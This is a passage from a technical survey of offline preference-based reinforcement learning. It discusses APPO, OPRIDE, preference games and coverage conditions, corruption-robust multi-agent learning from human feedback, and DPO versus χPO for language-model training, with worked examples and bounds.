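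Kang and Oh also tested APPO with only 100 labels, and on one task it outperformed IQL trained with true rewards. When they varied the number of recordings but kept 1,000 labels, APPO's results changed more gradually than MR's. Each training run took three to four hours on a single consumer graphics card, so the program is practical to run.

### When wrong rewards give good results

As the pen tasks suggested, a method can score well without learning from preferences. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported that offline algorithms can perform well even when their rewards are wrong, and called this the survival instinct. Pessimistic algorithms assign a low value to unfamiliar behaviour, so they stay close to the recordings. If 90% of the recorded attempts at a task succeed, an algorithm that copies them will also succeed about 90% of the time, even if its reward estimate is pure noise.

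APPO also behaves this way when its penalty weight, in the theorem's form, is zero.

Yang and colleagues tested for this effect in *OPRIDE*, which presents a method for choosing which recordings judges should compare. They trained the same offline algorithm on seven Meta-World tasks using zero rewards, random rewards or the true reward multiplied by −1. The scores below are normalised returns, which can exceed 100.

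| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |

Training with a reward of zero does almost as well as learning from preferences on push, and training with a reward that favours the worst behaviour does almost as well on soccer. Averaged over the seven tasks, training with a reward of zero gets about 61% of OPRIDE's score. Coffee-push and sweep are much better tests because the preferences make a large difference there.

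The usual safeguard is to fill the data set with mediocre or bad behaviour. All of Li and colleagues' recordings were slightly perturbed versions of a hand-written solution. Yang and colleagues reduced the share of such recordings to 5%. Their results on push and soccer show that this safeguard doesn't always work, so a benchmark needs runs with wrong rewards as well as a suitable mix of recordings.

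Kang and Oh chose Choi and colleagues' data sets for this reason, and state that random or constant rewards don't lead to successful policies on them. The recordings include many failures from early in the agents' training. Kang and Oh also built data sets for two tasks. They added noise to every action, and only one twelfth of the recordings came from an expert at the exact task. On dial-turn, APPO succeeded 32% of the time with 500 labels and 39% with 1,000, compared with 16% and 26% for MR. On sweep-into with 1,000 labels, APPO succeeded 15% of the time and MR 8%.

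However, the survival instinct depends on the algorithm as well as the data. APPO with random rewards might succeed on a data set where IQL with random rewards fails, because APPO's pessimism works differently. Kang and Oh's comparisons don't include APPO with random or constant rewards, and this control would be especially useful for the button tasks. APPO's success rate on button-press-topdown-wall is about the same with 1,000 labels as with 500, which could be because 500 labels are enough or because the labels contribute little.

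### Comparable results from 2026

OPRIDE uses only ten comparisons per task. Its scores on ten Meta-World tasks average about 67 (the paper's table reports their average as 65.3), and those of the best competing method average 57. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, the averages are 57 and 53. Yang and colleagues use different data sets and measure returns instead of success rates, so these numbers don't show whether OPRIDE is better than APPO. OPRIDE also chooses each comparison after seeing the previous answers, which a strictly offline method can't do.

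That choice accounts for much of its success. When the pairs are chosen at random and the rest of the method is unchanged, the score falls from 78.5 to 28.7 on sweep and from 79.0 to 13.8 on a peg-insertion task. On an easier reaching task, it falls only from 88.0 to 83.3. At least on the harder tasks, choosing the ten pairs well seems to help more than making careful use of random ones.

OPRIDE's theorem covers a strategy that searches confidence sets for the two policies whose relative merits are most uncertain, but the implementation trains several reward and value networks and picks the pair of recorded trajectories on which they disagree most. When it trains the final policy, it also lowers the discount factor wherever the value estimates vary most, a form of pessimism that the theorem doesn't cover.

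FB-PbRL, the method based on reward-free representations, makes part of the optimisation easier by describing the task as a vector of a few hundred numbers. While the representation stays fixed, finding the vector that best fits the preferences is a convex problem, so gradient descent can reach the global minimum. Yang and colleagues found that this search alone often gave a vector far from those of the recorded segments. The full method therefore adjusts the representation at the same time, which makes the problem non-convex. They report that the full method's advantage over earlier offline methods extends to Meta-World.

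Their experiments also illustrate how a reward model can fail even when a strong algorithm uses it. On two tasks with a simulated two-legged robot, they fitted rewards to preferences with the Bradley-Terry model and compared them with the true rewards. The estimates clustered in the middle of the range, and policies based on them had much lower returns than those based on the true rewards. FB-PbRL avoids a separate reward model for this reason, whereas APPO keeps one and relies on the reward player to limit the effect of its errors.

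## When the opponent is another policy

A better reward model doesn't help if no reward function fits the judges' preferences. Some methods therefore drop the reward and look for a policy that no other policy can beat. The opponent is then another policy, which changes what the recordings have to cover.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. No reward function can fit these results, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

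Such a cycle can arise even if every judge has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the judges rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, and each judge follows their ranking 80% of the time. Two thirds of the judges favour A over B, so A beats B in $\tfrac23 \times 0.8 + \tfrac13 \times 0.2 = 60\%$ of comparisons. B beats C and C beats A at the same rate.

If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same reward. If the data compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

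*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence of intransitive human choices. It also notes that Bradley-Terry reward models agree with only about 70% of preference labels in practice. This low agreement is weak evidence for cycles, because ordinary randomness in the labels can also produce it. If the returns in every pair differed by 0.85, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 70% of the labels.

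They also trained two kinds of model on the same preferences. One scores each answer separately, and the other reads two answers together and predicts which wins. On a standard benchmark, the model that reads both answers was more accurate on reasoning questions. Its accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 74.2%, with a small network, and 94.8%, compared with 87.8%, with a larger one. In the other categories, the difference was less than two percentage points. The result favours direct comparison, but comparing two solutions may be easier than scoring each one alone.

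### The preference game

Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, and let $P(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ be the average of this probability when $\pi^1$ supplies $a$ and $\pi^2$ supplies $b$. In the preference game, one player chooses $\pi^1$ to raise this average and the other chooses $\pi^2$ to lower it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Because the players have symmetric roles, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival. In the cycle above, the equilibrium policy picks each option a third of the time. A policy that always picks A would lose 60% of the time to one that always picks C.

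The reward player in APPO represents uncertainty about the reward, so a learner that knew the true reward would not need it. In the preference game, the rival matters even if the learner knows every preference exactly, because success is defined as doing well against rivals. An offline learner in this game has to deal with both the rival and its uncertainty about the preferences.

The game handles cycles, but how much better one outcome is than another affects it only through the win rate. Suppose a safe action always returns 2, while a risky one returns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The risky action has twice the average return, but under the Bradley-Terry model the safe one wins 53% of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always plays safe. Likewise, in the earlier example where 70% of judges mildly prefer B and 30% strongly prefer A, the equilibrium policy always picks B.

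Ye and colleagues add a penalty that keeps both players close to an initial policy $\pi_0$. For single-step problems, where an answer $a$ responds to a prompt, the payoff is

$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2) = P(\pi^1,\pi^2) - \frac1\eta \mathrm{KL}(\pi^1 \,\|\, \pi_0) + \frac1\eta \mathrm{KL}(\pi^2 \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. (This $\eta$ is unrelated to APPO's step size.) The penalised game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy $\pi$:

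$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{\eta P(a,\pi)}$$

Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, with the penalty, the odds between two answers can change by a factor of at most $e^\eta$. The change can be much smaller. In the three-action example, B beats A 57.4% of the time. If $\pi_0$ matches the recordings, B's odds relative to A grow only by a factor of $e^{0.074\eta}$. Making B nine times as likely as A requires $\eta$ of about 59.

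### Why covering the equilibrium is not enough

With a reward function, pessimism only needs data that cover the policy one hopes to match. In a preference game, covering the equilibrium policy is not enough. If the equilibrium is always to answer $x$, data from that policy contain only comparisons of $x$ with itself, which come out 50/50 by chance and don't show whether some other answer $y$ beats $x$.

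Suppose the data compare $x$ only with $x$ and $y$ only with $y$. Either $x$ always beats $y$ or $y$ always beats $x$. The data cover the equilibrium in both cases, but the learner can't tell from them which case holds. Define a policy's gap as one half minus its worst win rate. If the learner answers $x$ with probability $p$, its gap is $(1-p)/2$ in the first case and $p/2$ in the second. These add up to 1/2, so the gap is at least 1/4 in one of the cases, however many labels there are.

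Drawing both sides of each pair independently from one behaviour policy would put $x$ and $y$ in the same comparison, but it wouldn't solve the general problem. For example, the recordings might contain only $x$ and $z$, which tie, and never a third answer $y$.

| How the missing answer $y$ does | An equilibrium | Gap of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ties with $x$, always beats $z$ | Always $x$ | Half the probability of $z$ |
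| Ties with $z$, always beats $x$ | Always $z$ | Half the probability of $x$ |
| Always loses to both | Always $x$ or always $z$ | Half the probability of $y$ |

The recordings look the same in all three cases and cover an equilibrium in each. The three gaps again add up to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/6 or more.

A reward function would rule out the first two cases, because two options with equal rewards must do equally well against $y$. A reward also lets the learner infer comparisons that nobody has made. If $x$ beats $z$ 60% of the time and $y$ beats $z$ 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that $y$ beats $x$ 61% of the time. Without a reward or some other restriction, the win rate of $y$ against $x$ could be anything.

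### Unilateral coverage

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, studied this problem for recordings that include rewards. In a zero-sum Markov game, two players act in a shared environment, and one tries to maximise the total reward that the other tries to minimise. Cui and Du introduced unilateral coverage, which requires the data to cover an equilibrium and every change of policy by one player alone. If $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ is the equilibrium and $d_h$ the probability of a state and a pair of actions at step $h$, their constant is the largest value of

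$$\frac{d_h^{\pi^*,\nu}(s,a,b)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a,b)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_h^{\pi,\nu^*}(s,a,b)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a,b)}$$

over all steps, states, actions and alternative policies $\pi$ and $\nu$. If the game has several equilibria, the constant refers to the one that the data cover best.

The paper compares two one-step games to show that the condition is necessary. The first player chooses up or down to maximize the payoff, and the second chooses left or right to minimize it.

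| Actions | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 | Share of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Up, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Down, right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
| Down, left | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The equilibrium of game 1 is up and left, because the first player would get 0 by switching to down. The equilibrium of game 2 is down and right, because the second player would raise the payoff to 1 by switching to left. In each game, the data omits only one change of action, but the games can't be told apart from the recordings. Whatever strategies the algorithm returns, the two players' possible gains from switching add up to at least 0.25 in one of the games.

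This is a worst-case result, so a game with a missing comparison may still be learnable. For example, if payoffs can't exceed 1 and the first player gets 1 at the equilibrium, the learner needs no data on that player's alternatives.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend both sides of the result to preference labels. In their setting, several agents act together, and each pair of recordings has one label per agent. Each agent has its own reward function, and its labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The difficulty therefore comes from the other agents rather than from preference cycles, because stability depends on what each agent could gain by behaving differently.

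Zhang and colleagues prove by reduction that covering the equilibrium isn't enough. Anyone with recorded rewards can use them to generate preference labels. If an algorithm could find equilibria from such labels with coverage of the equilibrium alone, it could also do so from recorded rewards, which would contradict the earlier result. They also prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient for games in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their algorithm picks the joint policy with the smallest pessimistic estimate of the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. They note that the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

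The paper's coverage measure has a flaw in simple cases. It uses a matrix of feature differences between paired recordings, with a fixed constant $c$ added to the diagonal. In a one-step game with $k$ joint actions, each with its own feature, the measured uncertainty of any policy never falls below $1/\sqrt{kc}$, because differences can't determine the overall level of the rewards. With nine joint actions and $c=1$, this lower bound is 1/3. An equilibrium depends only on differences in each agent's returns, so the flaw seems to lie in the measure rather than in what the data can support.

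In experiments with simulated particles and the cooking game Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues found that adding trivial trajectories to expert recordings greatly improved the results, and that recordings of unilateral changes also helped. But the program they ran differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It fits rewards, penalises behaviour that is rare in the recordings, and uses a learning method designed for cooperative teams. The experiments therefore support using varied recordings more than they test the theorem.

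### A pessimistic algorithm for general preferences

Ye and colleagues' offline algorithm applies the logic of FREEHAND to the preference game. Given $n$ labelled comparisons and a class $\mathcal P$ of possible preference functions, it works as follows:

1. Find the preference function $\hat P$ in $\mathcal P$ that makes the labels most probable.
2. Keep every function whose squared differences from $\hat P$, added up over the recorded pairs, come to at most $\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)$.
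3. Return the policy with the highest payoff against the worst combination of a rival policy and a preference function from this set.

If $\mathcal P$ contains the true preference function, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the returned policy's worst payoff is below the equilibrium value by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ compares errors on the equilibrium policy's games with errors on the recorded pairs:

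$$C = \max_{\pi^2,\,P}\; \frac{\big(P(\pi^*,\pi^2) - \hat P(\pi^*,\pi^2)\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(P(a^1,a^2) - \hat P(a^1,a^2))^2\big]}$$

This bound has no $\kappa$ because the loss and the error are both measured in win probabilities, and the proof never converts them into rewards. The number of comparisons needed can still be large. If $C$ is 10 and the logarithm is 20, the bound is $80/\sqrt n$, which falls below 0.5 after 25,600 comparisons and reaches 0.05 after about 2.6 million.

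The maximum over $\pi^2$ makes this a form of unilateral coverage. If each win rate can vary independently and the equilibrium is always $x$, then $C$ is one over the share of the rarest comparison between $x$ and another answer. In a game with ten answers, the data must include the nine comparisons with $x$ but not the other 36. If the equilibrium mixes several answers, the data must include more comparisons. In the cycle of A, B and C, the kind of case that motivates the game, the data must include every comparison among the three, so unilateral coverage requires the same comparisons as full coverage.

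The three-action example shows how much larger the coefficient can be without a reward function. The equilibrium without a KL penalty is the policy "always B", but only one pair in 5,000 compares B with C, so the coefficient $C$ is 5,000. With a reward function, the comparable squared coefficient for "always B" is about 4.4, because FREEHAND only requires a comparison between B and the recorded behaviour.

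Pessimism here can also lead the learner to play poorly covered actions, which a pessimistic learner with a reward function avoids. Suppose the labels establish that B beats A 57.4% of the time but don't show how C does against either. A rival that always plays C might then beat both every time, and the only protection is to play C as well, since C ties with itself. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic solution is to play B and C half the time each, which guarantees a win rate of at least 25%. Its average reward is 0.5, below the 0.53 of the recordings.

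The KL penalty limits the hedging. With $\eta = 1$, C's probability can't rise above about 0.3%. At $\eta = 59$, where B would become nine times as likely as A under the true preferences, the limit is too loose to matter.

### Replacing the worst rival with the best trade-off

In a refined theorem for the same algorithm, Ye and colleagues replace the maximum over rivals with a minimum. Let $\underline J(\pi^*,\pi^2)$ be the equilibrium policy's payoff against $\pi^2$ under the worst preference function in the set, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the rival that makes this payoff lowest. The loss is then at most

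$$\min_{\pi^2}\left\{ 4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C(\pi^2)\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \underline J(\pi^*,\pi^2) - \underline J(\pi^*,\tilde\pi) \right\}$$

where $C(\pi^2)$ measures coverage of the equilibrium policy against one particular rival. The data no longer have to cover every rival. They have to cover one that is nearly as damaging as $\tilde\pi$ in the pessimistic estimate. The theorem doesn't require the user to know this rival, because the minimum appears only in the analysis.

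Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) introduced the condition in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, where they proved a similar trade-off for data with recorded rewards. Their requirement is never stricter than unilateral coverage and is the same in the worst case.

The improvement depends on why the missing rival is harmless. Suppose the equilibrium policy nearly always outputs $x$, the data contain no comparisons of $x$ with $y$, and $\mathcal P$ does not restrict the result of that comparison. The pessimistic estimate then assumes that $y$ always wins. Without a KL penalty, replacing $y$ with the well-covered rival "always $x$" adds 0.5 to the bound, which makes the bound useless.

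The penalty can reduce this damage because it also applies when a rival moves away from $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ gives $y$ a probability of 1%, the added term is about 0.02 at $\eta=1$ but about 0.27 at $\eta=20$. The other way to reduce the damage is a preference class that lets the learner infer how $y$ performs from related comparisons. The refinement therefore helps when something besides the labels already limits the damage from uncovered rivals.

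### Corrupted preferences with several agents

As with a single learner, an adversary can misrepresent a rarely compared option by changing a few labels. The adversary has more targets when the learner needs an equilibrium, because a single profitable change of policy can make a joint policy unstable.

In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) give what they believe is the first systematic analysis of this problem. They study linear Markov games with one Bradley-Terry label per agent, where an attacker can alter both the trajectories and the labels in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labelled pairs.

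| Coverage of the clean data | Goal | Error from corruption | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nash equilibrium | $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ | Intractable |
| Unilateral | Nash equilibrium | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | Intractable |
| Unilateral | Coarse correlated equilibrium | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | Quasi-polynomial |

Uniform coverage means that the data represent every direction in feature space. The error is then almost proportional to $\varepsilon$, so halving the number of corrupt pairs roughly halves this part of the bound. Under unilateral coverage, the same improvement requires removing three quarters of the corrupt pairs. All three bounds also grow with the number of agents and have a sampling error proportional to one over the square root of the number of pairs.

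With uniform coverage, the algorithm estimates each agent's reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which leaves out the pairs that fit worst. It then computes high and low estimates of the value functions and returns the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. With unilateral coverage, the estimated rewards may be wrong in directions that the data don't represent, so the algorithm uses gradient steps to search a confidence set for the worst rewards. The true gradient depends on a policy that the data may not cover, so Nika and colleagues approximate it with average feature differences between the two sides of the recorded pairs.

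The other factors in the unilateral bound are large. The corruption term is proportional to $H^{5/2}d^{3/4}\sqrt\varepsilon$ per agent, where $d$ is the number of features. With $H=10$ steps, $d=10$ features and $\varepsilon=1\%$ corruption, this expression is about 180, while returns in the model lie between −32 and 32. The bound may overstate the harm, but it provides no useful guarantee at this level of corruption.

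### KL regularisation instead of explicit pessimism

Unilateral coverage has another drawback, which Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, call the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". The condition is defined in terms of the equilibrium that the algorithm is supposed to find, so the user would have to know that equilibrium to check whether the data are sufficient. They propose a condition based on a known reference policy for each player. The data must cover every case in which one player changes policy and all the others follow their reference policies.

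Their algorithm for one-step games, called GANE, also drops the confidence sets. It fits each player's reward by least squares and returns an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, with a KL penalty that keeps each player near its reference policy. For $m$ players and $n$ recordings, the total amount that players could gain by changing policy is at most of order

$$\frac{m\,\eta\, C_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\eta m}\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{n}$$

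up to logarithmic factors, where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the new coverage constant and $|\mathcal Q|$ is the size of the reward class.

This bound shrinks like $1/n$, whereas the bounds for methods with explicit pessimism shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. The reason is easiest to see with one player. If the estimated rewards are wrong by a small amount $e$, the penalised policy shifts by an amount proportional to $\eta e$. Near the maximum of the penalised objective, a small shift causes only a second-order loss, which is proportional to $\eta e^2$, and $e^2$ shrinks like $1/n$. With two players, each player's policy is a best response in the estimated game, so the first-order errors cancel in the same way.

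Chen and Zhang's theorem assumes noisy numerical rewards. It should also apply to one-step preference games, since a label of 0 or 1 is a noisy observation of the win probability. It doesn't directly apply when each agent has Bradley-Terry labels and the rewards are unobserved.

The new coverage condition introduces the factor $e^{\eta m}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps each player's equilibrium probabilities within a factor of $e^\eta$ of the reference probabilities. Data that cover changes from the reference therefore also cover changes from the equilibrium, with a constant at most $e^{\eta(m-1)}$ times as large.

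KL regularisation replaces explicit pessimism most convincingly when the user wants only a small change from the reference. In the three-action preference game, with the recordings as the reference, $e^{\eta m}$ is about 7 at $\eta=1$, but the equilibrium probability of B is only 10.7%, up from 10%. At $\eta=59$, $e^{\eta m}$ is about $10^{51}$. If B always beat A, an $\eta$ of about 9 would make B nine times as likely, but $e^{\eta m}$ would still be about 40 million.

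The new condition is easier to check than unilateral coverage, but it isn't always easier to satisfy. If the reference is the behaviour policy and the two sides of each pair are independent, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is one over the share of the rarest answer. In the example it is 1,000 because C is the rarest answer, even though C is a bad action. If an answer never appears in the data, the estimated constant is infinite.

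The charge of circularity is also less serious for the existing theorems than it sounds. Cui and Du's algorithm doesn't use the coverage constant, so its guarantee holds whenever the data are good enough, even if the user doesn't know that they are. But the user then can't tell when to rely on the guarantee. The coverage constants for single learners have the same weakness.

### Computing an equilibrium

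Even with perfect data, someone still has to compute the equilibrium. For two players with opposed interests and a short list of actions, this is a linear programme. Cui and Du's algorithm solves two such problems for each state and step, one with low value estimates for the maximising player and one with high estimates for the minimising player. Its total gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^* S A B H^3}{n}}$$

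up to logarithmic factors, where $C^*$ is the unilateral coverage constant, $S$ is the number of states and $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions.

Ye and colleagues' offline algorithm is harder to run because it must search the rival policies and also find the worst preference function in a set. The oracle they assume handles solving the game for a known preference function, but not the search for the worst one. The same kind of obstacle makes FREEHAND intractable with neural networks. Ye and colleagues' experiments don't test their offline algorithm.

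With more than two players, or players whose interests are only partly opposed, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and no known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. Nika and colleagues, like Chen and Zhang, therefore use coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a shared signal may coordinate the players' actions, and no player can gain by committing to a separate policy before seeing its part of the signal. Chen and Zhang's iterative algorithm for finding one has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n + 1/T$ after $T$ rounds, so it does not keep the faster rate. In a two-player preference game without a KL penalty, nothing is lost by this relaxation, because each player's part of a coarse correlated equilibrium is already a Nash equilibrium policy. With more players, the relaxation requires that they can share a signal when they act.

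*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), by the same two authors, keeps the Nash equilibrium but restricts the game. In an α-potential game, the change in a single function matches any player's gain from changing policy to within $\alpha$. Maximising that function gives a policy from which no player can gain more than $2\alpha$ plus any optimisation error. Every finite game is an α-potential game for a large enough $\alpha$, but the bound may then be too large to rule anything out.

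The 60% cycle is such a case. If the first player starts on A and the second on B, and they take turns switching to the option that beats the other's current choice, they are back where they started after six switches. Each switch gains 0.2 for the player who makes it. The potential function must return to its starting value, so its errors over the six switches add up to 1.2, and $\alpha$ is at least 0.2. The guarantee then allows a gain of 0.4, although no player in this game can gain more than 0.2.

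### When there are several equilibria

In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and a player's policy from any equilibrium guarantees that player at least that value against every opponent, so it doesn't matter much which equilibrium the algorithm finds. Cui and Du need the data to cover only one equilibrium. In Ye and colleagues' game, the KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique.

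Equilibria can differ greatly in reward when the players' interests are not opposed. Suppose two agents each receive a reward of 1 if both choose A, 0.1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both A and B are equilibria. If the recordings contain every combination except A with A, they satisfy unilateral coverage for the B equilibrium. An algorithm that returns B for both agents has a Nash gap of zero, although each agent receives a tenth of the reward it could. The guarantees bound what one agent could gain by changing its policy while the other agent's stays fixed, but moving from B to the better equilibrium requires both agents to change together.

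## Offline preference training of language models

When developers train a language model on recorded preferences, the prompt $x$ is the state and a whole response $a$ is the action, so every episode has one step. Each record contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one the judge preferred. Both responses usually come from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model at the start of this training and has already learned to imitate example responses.

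Some of the earlier difficulties disappear in this setting. Text changes only when the model adds a token, so the dynamics are known and learning needs no transition model or value class. Sampling more responses from the model requires only computation, and learning remains offline as long as nobody labels them. Coverage is the main problem. For example, if a summary has 53 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of one half, the whole summary has a probability of about $10^{-16}$.

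The usual objective rewards good responses and penalises distance from the reference model:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(x,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight in ATAC and OPAC.) The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward estimate to the labels. It then repeatedly samples responses from the current model, scores them with the estimate and adjusts the model.

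### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method, DPO, starts from the policy that maximises $J_\beta$ for a given reward function:

$$\pi_r(a\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x)$$

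Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Substituting the difference into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives a loss that depends only on the model being trained. For a preferred response $a^+$ and a rejected response $a^-$, it is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid x)}\right)$$

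Training requires only the recorded pairs. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO behaves on responses unlike those in the data and how overoptimisation would appear in DPO.

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the preference data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain one comparison, in which a is preferred to b. The loss is at its minimum when b's probability is zero, however the rest is divided between a and c. One minimiser gives a and c a probability of 0.5 each, which lowers the average reward from 0.675 to 0.5.

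### Coverage for DPO and for RLHF

The minimiser in that example implies an infinite reward difference between a and b, but *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can also fail when its implied rewards are nearly correct on recorded responses. Suppose the reference model never produces a third response, and the implied rewards of the other two are each too low by 0.01. At $\beta = 0.05$, a common setting, their probabilities are then $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$ times the correct values. The remaining 18% of the probability goes to the third response, so the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite and $J_\beta$ is $-\infty$.

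The infinite loss comes from the KL term. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving 18% of the probability lowers expected reward by at most 0.18. Language models also give every sequence of tokens some positive probability, so the divergence would be large but finite. The result shows that bad policies can fit the data well, but it does not show that training tends to find them.

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO succeeds under global coverage, which requires that no policy makes any response more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as likely as the reference model does. If the implied rewards have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, DPO's loss is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt\varepsilon$. For unrestricted policies, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is one over the reference model's probability of its rarest response, which is at least $10^{16}$ for summaries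 like the one above.

RLHF needs less, provided that its reward estimate is bounded. The policy it returns must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, whose divergence from itself is zero. If estimated rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the gain in estimated reward is at most $2R'$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

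The reference model then only has to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues call RLHF an online method because it samples new responses during training, but it uses the same fixed set of labels as DPO.

The difference between the two requirements can be small in practice. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the allowed divergence is 40. A policy that always writes the 53-token summary has a divergence of $53\ln 2$, or about 37, so RLHF's condition must cover this policy too, and RLHF's coverage constant is then also at least $10^{16}$. The theorem separates the methods most clearly when the reference model gives some responses a probability of exactly zero.

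### Replacing the KL penalty

KL is a weak penalty because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a million, and a new policy gives it a probability of one half. The KL divergence is only about 6. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, instead use the average ratio

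$$C^\pi = \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right]$$

which is about 250,000 in this case. Up to a constant factor and shift, it equals the chi-squared divergence between the two policies.

This quantity matches the error it has to control. If the reward estimate has a typical error of $\epsilon$ on recorded pairs, its average error on the responses of a policy $\pi$ is at most about $\epsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. A penalty of $\beta C^\pi$ leaves at most

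$$\epsilon\sqrt{C^\pi} - \beta C^\pi \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

whatever policy the algorithm chooses. The data therefore only have to cover the policy one hopes to match, which pays the penalty too.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, adds this penalty to DPO by changing the implied reward from $\beta\log z$ to $\beta(z + \log z)$, where $z = \pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$. It also limits the difference in implied reward between the two responses in a pair. χPO keeps the logarithm because it ensures that every probability is positive, which is necessary for expressing rewards in terms of the policy. At $\beta=0.05$, raising $z$ from 1 to 100 takes an extra implied reward of 0.23 in DPO and 5.2 in χPO. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, errors in estimating them are too small to raise $z$ that much in χPO.

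The three-action example illustrates the difference. After the unlucky draw, the reward estimates for A, B and C are 0, 0.29 and 1, although B is the best action and C the worst. Suppose both methods turn these estimates into a policy, using the recordings as the reference policy.

| $\beta$ | Probability of C, KL | True reward, KL | Probability of C, χPO | True reward, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
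| 0.2 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.4% | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 0.20 | 1.7% | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.20 | 7.8% | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | 0.20 | 71% | 0.38 |

The KL version does not get much above 0.56 for any choice of $\beta$, because a penalty strong enough to keep the probability of C low also keeps the probability of B low. χPO has a range of settings in which B gains most of the probability and C gains little, but it also fails if $\beta$ is too small.

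For a target policy $\pi^*$ and $n$ labelled pairs, the loss of χPO with the best $\beta$ is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

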